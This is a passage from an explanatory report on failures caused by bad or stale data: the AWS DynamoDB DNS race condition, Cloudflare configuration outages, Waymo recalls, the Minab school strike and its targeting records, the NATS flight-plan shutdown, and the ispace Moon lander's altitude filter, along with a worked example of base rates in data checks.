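Before a worker applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to DynamoDB's names one by one, and may have to wait for the lock at each. This is normally quick enough that the check is still valid when the worker finishes. On 19 October, one worker failed to get a lock several times in a row. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing plans and the other workers kept applying them.

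The timeline below uses invented plan numbers, adapted from Howard's talk. Worker A is the delayed one.

| Step | Worker A | Worker B | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes plan 110 and checks that it is newer than 109 | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits for the lock | Applies newer plans, ending with 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Still waiting | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and applies 110 without checking again | Still deleting | 110 |
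| 5 | | Deletes 110 | None |

Both workers used outdated information. Worker A had compared its plan with plan 109, which was no longer in use. Worker B measured plan 110's distance from plan 145, which it had just applied but worker A had since replaced.

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. Slightly different timing would have made it harmless, because if worker A had applied plan 110 before worker B applied plan 145, plan 145 would have replaced it.

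A longer delay might also have been harmless, according to the formal model in Demirbas's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). In this model, a worker abandons its plan if it finds that the plan has already been deleted. TLA+ is a language for describing a system precisely enough that a program can check every possible order of events. The first version of the model treated receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up as one indivisible step, and it had no race condition. The race appeared when these became three separate steps, because another worker could then act between them.

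The designers had expected workers to install a slightly outdated plan occasionally, which would do no lasting harm because the next update would replace it. They had not expected a worker to install a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use.

Even then, the next worker with a newer plan should have repaired the damage almost at once. But each update also changed a "rollback record", which pointed to the plan previously in use so that an operator could quickly return to it. The two changes formed a single transaction, so either both took effect or neither did. Because the previous plan had been deleted, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the whole transaction failed. Having three workers didn't help, because they all ran the same code and failed in the same way.

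Five of the mechanisms involved in the outage were each a sensible precaution on their own: the multiple workers, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that AWS had added them to make the system more reliable.

### How a three-hour fault became a fourteen-hour outage

Programs that looked up DynamoDB's name received a valid reply with no addresses and no error message. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am. One alarm had pointed directly at the cause, but Howard says it took 15 minutes to find among hundreds of others. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the workers, which had broken. The engineers restored the records at 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40, as resolvers discarded the empty answers they had stored.

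By then the fault had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software keeps a "lease" on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but as the leases expired, EC2 stopped treating the servers as available for new virtual machines. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which restored the leases by 5:28 am.

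New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. Some failed an automatic health check because it ran before their settings arrived, so the system removed working load balancers and computers from service, then returned them when they passed the next check. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors.

AWS's customer support site failed in a different way. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-information system if requests to that system failed. Instead, the system returned invalid replies. The site accepted them and locked out legitimate customers.

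The effects reached beyond Virginia. Some users of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region because Redshift looked up their user groups in Virginia. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* cites the network analysis firm Ookla, which says that many supposedly global services depend on the Virginia region for identity checks or data.

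### The Cloudflare file that was too long

Four weeks later, on 18 November, a faulty configuration file disrupted Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The model reads a file listing the "features", or traits of a request, that it should consider. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to all its servers.

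At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions to improve security. The query retrieved the columns of a certain table but didn't specify which database the table was in, so under the new permissions it also returned the columns of the table's underlying copies and listed them as extra features. The software had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the program that handled web traffic crashed when it tried to load the file. Visitors to customers' websites received error pages.

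The older version of this program kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set their sites to block bots therefore also blocked many real people.

The cause was hard to find because engineers were updating the database in stages. At first, only some parts of the database produced the bad file, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered as good and bad files went out. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic by returning to an earlier version. All services were working normally by 17:06.

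### Why Cloudflare trusted its own file

Cloudflare promised to check the configuration files it generates in the same way as user input, which programmers expect to be malformed or malicious because anyone can send it. This file came from Cloudflare's own query and had always been the same size. The limit of 200 existed to save memory and time. It also worked as a plausibility check by detecting the bad file, but nobody had written a safe response for when a file exceeded it. In a later progress report, Cloudflare blamed "code that assumed inputs would always be valid" (Cloudflare, 2026).

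This assumption was reasonable only while everything that affected the file stayed the same. The permissions change was unrelated to bots and made the database's query results more complete, but it broke the file.

Cloudflare also treated configuration as less dangerous than software. Its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that the company released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, while configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare had good reason to make these changes quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly, but a configuration file can stop a server just as new software can.

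### Checking data at the point of use

Cloudflare's servers now refuse a file they can't read and keep using the old one. If they have no old file, they let traffic through without proper bot detection. These changes would have prevented the error pages in November. They would not catch a file with 60 well-formed but wrong features, which could produce misleading scores without causing a crash. Letting traffic through also lets more bots in, though for most websites that is better than being offline.

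A format or size check would not have stopped plan 110, which was valid but outdated. Worker A needed to repeat its freshness check after it acquired the lock. The lock would then have kept the result valid, because each transaction fails if another worker has taken the lock. The freshness check would also need an exception for operators who deliberately return to an older plan.

AWS said it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans. Howard reports that the team had fixed and validated the code by 22 October and installed it in every region by 28 October. To validate the fix, they built their own TLA+ model and used Amazon's AI assistant to compare the model with the code. The original design had no race. Later changes to the code introduced it, so a model made only at the design stage would have missed it.

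The team is also considering a slow route for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies. Most plans came from routine changes that could have waited for hours, and Howard says the race would never have appeared with fewer plans. But engineers would seldom use the fast route, and might discover a fault in it only during an emergency, as happened with Hitomi's safe mode.

### Releasing changes in stages

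By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration gradually, monitors the effects and reverses changes that cause trouble. Cloudflare expects the system would now catch the November file after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because the file caused crashes as soon as servers loaded it.

The old arrangement caused another outage before this work was finished. On 5 December 2025, engineers turned off an internal testing tool through the system that updates every server within seconds. They used a "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty rule, on a type of rule nobody had used it on before. According to Cloudflare's report on the December outage (2025), this triggered an old software error and disrupted customers accounting for 28% of the company's web traffic for about 25 minutes.

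Staged release also fails if the damage appears only after the health checks. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) is Microsoft's account of an outage of its own web delivery service on 29 October 2025. A faulty configuration passed the checks at every stage because the servers crashed only later, when they cleaned up old data in the background. Microsoft now makes servers finish this processing before a release can continue, and waits longer between stages. After the outage, a customer's change took about 45 minutes to reach the whole network, compared with 5 to 10 before.

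Trying plan 110 on a few servers first would probably not have exposed the AWS fault, because the plan's contents were sound. Dividing DynamoDB into separate units would have limited the damage. Howard says AWS is working towards this, with a separate DNS management system for each unit, so that one mistake can't affect a whole region.

### Keeping a last known good version

Cloudflare ended its November outage by sending out an earlier file, and its servers can now switch to an earlier file automatically. For the bot file, a version that is a few hours old is much better than one that crashes the server. The AWS outage started with an old plan, so a rule of always preferring older data would not have helped there.

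The saved version can also be bad. During Microsoft's staged release, the faulty configuration passed every check, so it replaced the "last known good" copy. Tiwari and colleagues say that reloading the configurations on crashed servers took about four and a half hours. Microsoft's remedies include a separate process on each server that loads every new configuration first, so that a crash there doesn't interrupt traffic.

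AWS had kept old plans for the same purpose, but its code couldn't handle the loss of the plan in use. AWS could still stop all automatic changes and leave the existing addresses in place. Engineers had done this worldwide by 5:38 am, which protected the other regions from the same race. DynamoDB could run for a while without new plans because AWS adds capacity well before it is needed.

### Limiting what automation may delete

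A limit on deletion can cap the amount deleted or protect particular items. AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove when health checks fail. This limit would have reduced the connection errors on the morning of 20 October, but it would not have prevented the original fault, because deleting one old plan was routine.

AWS needed a rule against deleting the plan in use. The check would have to be part of the deletion itself, or another worker could install the plan between the check and the deletion. The rule would not have stopped worker A from applying plan 110, but DynamoDB would have kept its addresses, and the next update could have replaced them.

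A limit on the amount of change would have been more useful to Cloudflare in February 2026, when it automated the removal of customers' address blocks as part of its safety work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that a new clean-up task was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty, so the server returned every block. The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, and full recovery took more than six hours from the start of the incident. Cloudflare has since promised a "circuit breaker" that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. This would have stopped the task sooner, but some customers would already have lost their connections.

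## Maps and location records that do not match the ground: robotaxis and the Minab strike

A robotaxi has both a stored map of the road and sensors that observe it, so it may detect a map error before acting on it. In May 2024 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix failed to do so and hit a telephone pole. Military planners also rely on stored records of places. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, apparently because American records still showed the building as part of a naval base.

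### What a robotaxi's map is for

Before companies such as Waymo offer rides in a city, they survey its streets with cars carrying lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The resulting map is much more detailed than a phone's navigation map. It typically gives the exact positions of lanes, kerbs, crossings, stop lines, traffic lights and signs, along with rules such as speed limits and permitted turns.

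The car works out its position by comparing its lidar measurements with the mapped features, which is usually more precise than satellite navigation. The map also shows what the sensors can't currently detect, such as a lane beyond the next bend or a traffic light hidden behind a lorry. The car relies on its sensors to detect things that aren't on the map, such as other vehicles, pedestrians and anything that has changed since the survey.

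In much simplified form, the software starts with the area that the map marks as drivable, then rules out the parts occupied by objects that the sensors have detected and the software has classified as worth avoiding. It has to classify them because the sensors also detect plastic bags, leaves and steam, and a car that braked hard for all of these would endanger the traffic behind it. The car could hit a pole if the map marks the pole's position as drivable and the software also classifies the pole as not worth avoiding.

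### The telephone pole in Phoenix

The car was pulling over in an alley to collect a passenger on 21 May 2024 when it struck a pole standing in the roadway, as Valdes-Dapena reports in *Waymo recalls driverless cars*. It was moving slowly, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars. It explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to Waymo, a collision of this kind could occur only if four conditions held at once:

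1. A pole or similar permanent object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system, which interprets the sensor data, gave the object a low "damage score".
3. The object was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define either quoted term. A hard road edge is presumably a boundary the car must not cross, such as a kerb, and a damage score presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. If so, the sensors had detected the pole, but the software treated it as something the car could safely hit.

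According to Waymo, correcting either fault, by adding a hard edge to the map or raising the damage score, would have made the car avoid the pole. Under the fourth condition, even a rubbish bin next to the pole might have prevented the crash.

The map evidently fell short of Waymo's own specifications, because one of the two remedies was to add the missing edges near poles so that it met them. As with the lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, the software took missing data to mean that no restriction applied. The low damage score was a separate mistake, and a Waymo spokesperson told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". Waymo left the cause blank on the form, so it did not explain there why the edge was missing or why the score was low.

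The map and the perception system back each other up less well if their errors tend to occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the map lacks an edge at 1 in 100 of the poles standing in a roadway, and that the perception system underrates 1 in 1,000 of them. If the two errors are unrelated, both occur at 1 pole in 100,000. But a pole in the middle of an alley is unusual, and what makes it hard to map correctly may also make it hard to classify. If the perception system underrates 1 in 50 of the poles without a mapped edge, both errors occur at 1 pole in 5,000, or 20 times as often.

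Waymo began correcting the map on the day of the crash and finished two weeks later. It also updated the software in every car between 29 May and 3 June. A corrected map protects a car only near poles that the mapping staff have found, while better software can also deal with poles added later. The map is still useful where the sensors misjudge an object, so Waymo was right to change both.

### Floods and closed freeways

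The filings for Waymo's two recalls in the spring of 2026 do not attribute either one to the map, although one recall also led to map changes.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down without stopping, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The sensors had detected the water in time, and the failure lay in how the software responded. The regulator's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) also attributes the problem to the software.

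While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, its interim measures included changing the map and its weather-related controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These changes did not correct an error in the map, since a survey of the street could not have recorded a flood that came later. They cover only floods that Waymo can anticipate.

The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of them:

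- In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp because they did not recognise them.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo took its cars off freeways while it improved the software, and began returning them on 25 June. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one.

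The map's role in the Phoenix incidents is uncertain. Waymo describes the construction there as "pre-planned", so the cars' data could have included the closures before they set off. Waymo has also made operational changes to better identify planned construction zones in advance, which suggests that the cars had lacked useful advance information. But it does not say whether its map was out of date or whether it had received the closure schedules. Waymo says the cars also missed the signs, which would have been enough to keep them out whatever the map showed.

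### What happened at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter, according to the Air Force Times. Counts of the dead differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. A letter from US senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths, and Iranian state media count 182, including 168 children.

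The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public account rests largely on satellite images and anonymous officials' statements to journalists. US responsibility is the best-supported part of that account. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) cites three sources who said that, within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. The New York Times (2026) matched satellite images and verified videos to a precision strike at about the same time as attacks on the neighbouring base.

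The reports also agree that the target record was years out of date. The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which appeared in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The timeline below combines this account with Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, as reported by the Air Force Times, and a Los Angeles Times report, as relayed by The Decoder in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

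| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the base | Military site |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances are complete | Military site |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings | Military site |
| 2019 | | An analyst notes the changes, but in a tool with no link to the target database |
| February 2026 | The school is open and has its own website | The target database still lists a military site |

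The data was stale, but its age may not fully explain the error. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the playground markings had been visible for at least a year. If both reports are right, the old image probably showed a school, and a careful second look at it might have been enough to reveal the error.

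Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the changes subtle and says reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new photographs with old ones. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's description of painted walls and a football pitch. Publishing the images the reviewers used would settle the matter.

### Two warnings

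The analyst's note from 2019 was correct and specific, but it never reached the people choosing targets. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Los Angeles Times found at least two intelligence databases that had never been connected to it. MIDB's automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

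The other warning reached people who could act on it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike.

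If that is correct, a check on the age of the data worked and people overrode it. Such an alert shows only that nobody has confirmed the record recently, not that a building has become a school, and commanders who see it on many targets may come to treat it as routine. Preventing overrides therefore requires a different remedy from getting the analyst's note through. Connecting the databases would have delivered the note, but a commander in a hurry could have bypassed it too, unless the software refused to put an unverified target forward.

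### What the Maven system did

The US military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It also identified which unit could best attack a given target and drew up options for the attack. Albergotti adds that Maven can suggest targets and help rank them, and that it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

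Whether AI selected the school is disputed. The Decoder says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Its sources thought human error more likely than a fault in new technology. Albergotti's sources also blame human analysts. They say the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades, and that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets.

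Bloomberg's later report emphasizes AI more, but it does not show that AI picked the school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that excessive reliance on AI was one contributing factor, along with the old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Maven had reduced the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not.

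These accounts are compatible, because people could have created the wrong record and Maven could then have carried it into a strike plan faster than before. The staff's mistaken expectation is the most useful detail for designers of such systems, because nobody checks a record when the analyst relies on the software to do it and the software has no such function.

### What people approved

Maven was not an operational agent as this report uses the term, because people approved the strikes. Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to attack a target and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if anything seemed odd. Nobody has established publicly whether they did so for Minab. It is also unclear whether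 Central Command ordered "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets nonstop over 48 hours would have had just under three minutes for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have had almost an hour. The number of reviewers is not public, so the speed of the campaign alone can't prove that the review was superficial. But more time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to look beyond the database, because nothing in the target record indicated a school.

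Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, which the laws of war require. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### The official statements

The Pentagon told CNN in July that "the investigation is ongoing". An investigator from outside Central Command had reportedly submitted a first version of the report in April. A US official told Cohen that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, so they needed further examination. In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections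 at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. By July he accepted that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

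Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. These functions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

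### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The US government has publicly explained a similar failure. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, gave the US account to the House intelligence committee that July. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. An intelligence officer had its street address but not its coordinates, and estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, which gave the embassy's location instead.

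Planners compared proposed targets with databases of places they must not bomb, and this separate check should have caught the mistake. But the Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, and the databases still gave its old address, although American diplomats had visited the new building. According to Tenet, none of the databases used to validate targets had the right location, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the error. One intelligence officer doubted the target's location and raised the matter before the attack, but failed to stop it. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

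In Belgrade, the target's coordinates were wrong from the start, and the embassy's recorded address had become outdated. At Minab, a single outdated record seems to have been enough to misdirect the strike.

### When the world can correct the record

The robotaxi in Phoenix had a fresh observation of the pole just before hitting it, but a cruise missile has no equivalent check on its target. Its guidance system can confirm that it is approaching the coordinates it was given, but not that the building there is still a barracks, so greater accuracy does not help if the coordinates are those of a school.

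Someone therefore has to make the last observation before launch. This is usually feasible for a fixed building on a list prepared well in advance. A recent satellite photograph would have been a real check on the Minab record, as would an internet search, because the school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. The record was not corrected later, partly because of how the military organised its reviews. Planners could require a new observation for every target whose record is older than a set limit.

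The response after an accident also matters. Waymo began correcting its map on the day of the crash. After the Minab strike, the military would normally have asked its analysts for a third, fuller stage of damage assessment, but it had not done so by early July, according to Cohen's sources. They also said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used it. A US official disputed part of this account and told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The campaign continued and had reached 13,000 targets after a month. Nobody outside the military can tell how many of the records for those targets were equally old.

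When a record and an observation disagree, the sensible rule is to follow whichever indicates danger, as long as stopping does little harm. A robotaxi in an alley can wait. On a freeway, an unnecessary stop may cause a crash, so the car must judge more accurately which warnings to act on. Postponing an attack on a building does even less harm than stopping a car, unless the commander fears losing the advantage of surprise.

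Some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review, according to the Los Angeles Times. A person needs to check because an enemy could label a barracks as a school. Review also requires enough staff. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, and that no civilian-harm official examined the Minab site before the strike.

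## When data checks reject valid data: British air traffic control and a Moon lander, 2023

Any check strict enough to catch bad data will sometimes reject good data. On 28 August 2023, a valid flight plan shut down UK air traffic control's flight plan processing system, disrupting travel for more than 700,000 people. Four months earlier, a Japanese Moon lander's software had rejected correct altitude readings, and the lander ran out of fuel about 5 kilometres above the surface.

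### The flight plan with two places called DVL

Airlines must file a plan for each flight through controlled airspace. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol converts the plan to a standard format, adds waypoints (named points along the route) and sends it to the countries concerned. NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, then uses a system called FPRSA-R to extract the UK part of the route for its controllers.

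The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The panel's final report, the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), explains what the software did:

1. It correctly identified the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, a waypoint called APSOV.
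2. It looked for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added this waypoint, and the software accepted only exit points that also appeared in the airline's original plan, so it moved on.
3. It passed over the next candidate, ETRAT, for the same reason.
4. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass almost six hours before it reached the UK.

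The software had therefore produced a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It could not process this route, so it raised an error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data away from controllers. In a common-cause failure, the backup system then took over, processed the same plan with the same code and also disconnected itself. The plan had arrived at 08:32, and both systems had disconnected within 20 seconds.

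The plan complied with international rules. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a short name with another, and the industry knows about the problem. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold for the failure to occur, including that the two places with the same name lay on either side of UK airspace and that the true exit point was missing from the airline's plan. FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million plans in five years without this combination occurring.

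### Six hours without automatic processing

FPRSA-R typically handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter only about 60 by hand. Controllers still had four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed routes and times. NATS limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, to 60 from 12:30 and to 30 from 13:00.

Restarting FPRSA-R did not help, because a separate message system kept sending it the same plan. The message system held each plan in a queue until FPRSA-R confirmed that it had processed the plan, and FPRSA-R shut down before confirming this one. The pause that staff had set up applied only to new messages. According to NATS, staff believed that no data was reaching FPRSA-R, so they wrongly ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and searched for a more complex fault. The error log did not identify the plan.

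The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, had built both systems and understood how they worked together. NATS engineers contacted it at 12:39, and by 12:58 it had told them how to isolate the message. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

Nobody reported a safety incident. About 5,600 flights used UK airspace that day, roughly a quarter fewer than NATS had forecast. The CAA estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of over three hours affected another 95,000, and shorter delays affected at least 300,000 more. Some people did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

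### Could the software have set one plan aside?

The panel concluded that FPRSA-R should have been able to quarantine the plan and continue with the others. NATS objected that the error stopped the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The supplier added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones may amend earlier ones.

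A later discovery weakened these objections. In June 2024 a NATS engineer gave the same plan to the original 2018 version of the software. A separate test in that version identified the route as nonsensical, and the software sent the plan to staff for manual entry and carried on processing the rest. The supplier had left this test out when it rewrote the code in 2021. NATS had not known the test existed, and none of the more than 400,000 plans it used to test the new version had the combination that caused the failure.

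The supplier's programmers had also missed the part of NATS's original design guide that described how to handle repeated waypoint names. NATS installed the correction in September 2023. The CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure that FPRSA-R keeps running when it meets other unforeseen errors.

The panel made 34 recommendations, including these:

- NATS should review how it assures its software, including whether its suppliers test enough.
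- NATS should explain which of its systems have backups that run different software, and which do not.
- NATS should match the engineers it has on site to the amount of air traffic. On the day of the failure, a public holiday, the engineer needed for a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive.
- NATS should consider warning airlines and airports earlier.
- The CAA should consider stronger financial incentives for NATS to provide a reliable service.

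According to the CAA's *Addendum* (2026), all 34 recommendations are now complete or part of continuing work. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) accepts NATS's evidence on using backup software that differs from the primary system's, but doesn't say whether the flight-plan backup now uses such software. NATS had told the panel that cost was the main obstacle, and neither NATS nor the supplier knew of another air traffic provider that used different backup software for this task.

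### The Moon lander and the crater rim

The lander belonged to the Tokyo company ispace and attempted its landing on 26 April 2023, Japan time. Its software continuously estimated the lander's altitude and compared the estimate with measurements from a laser rangefinder. A filter rejected any measurement too far from the estimate, to protect the lander if the sensor failed. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. According to ispace (2023), the filter treated the jump as a sensor fault, and the software ignored the sensor's altitude readings from then on.

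By the planned landing time, the software's altitude estimate had reached zero, but the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It had slowed to less than 1 metre per second for touchdown and kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out. A fall from 5 kilometres in the Moon's gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000), or about 127 metres per second. SpaceNews reports a speed of more than 100 metres per second, which fits this estimate.

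Like Hitomi's software, the lander's filter checked each reading against the estimate that the reading was supposed to correct. Once that estimate was wrong enough, the filter rejected correct readings and could accept wrong ones.

### How a new landing site changed the meaning of a jump

According to Quartz, the engineers had assumed that a large disagreement more likely came from a faulty sensor. That assumption was reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. After the mission's critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to the Atlas crater. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, says the company chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch. ispace had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route.

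Invented numbers can illustrate how much the move mattered. Suppose that a sensor fault causes a jump of this size in 1 landing out of 100, and that the ground on the plain causes one in 1 landing out of 10,000. A jump over the plain then means a fault about 99% of the time. On a route over the crater rim, the ground causes a jump on every landing, so the chance that the jump indicates a fault falls to about 1%. Rejecting the reading, which was almost always right over the plain, is now almost always wrong, even though the sensor and the filter are unchanged.

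With a terrain map of the new route, the software could have predicted the jump. It could also have accepted the readings once they stayed consistent with one another after the jump, although some sensor faults would look the same. When the lander did not touch the ground at the planned landing time, that was further evidence that the estimate was wrong. ispace changed the software for its second lander, but that one crashed too, in June 2025, as Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports.

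### Why most flagged records may be good

The proportion of records that are bad before anyone checks them is called the base rate. When it is low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 record in 1,000 is bad, and that a detector catches 95% of the bad records but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. Among 100,000 records:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
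| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged records are bad, or about 4.5%. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of bad records caught and *f* the share of good records wrongly flagged, the probability that a flagged record is bad is:

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Catching every bad record would raise the share of correct flags only to 4.8%, because almost all the flags come from good records. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Applying a second, equally accurate detector to the flagged records would raise it to 69%, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. The base rate matters just as much. If 1 record in 10 were bad, 84% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

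The flags are useful even when most of them are false. In this example, a flagged record is 45 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random, so it is worth checking but should not be rejected automatically.

False alarms can also be extremely rare and still expensive. The reports on FPRSA-R describe one shutdown of this kind in more than 15 million plans. It cost at least £75 million because the system stopped processing all plans. Typing in the one rejected plan would have taken someone about seven minutes, at the usual manual rate of 60 plans an hour across seven terminals.

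### When a check is worth its cost

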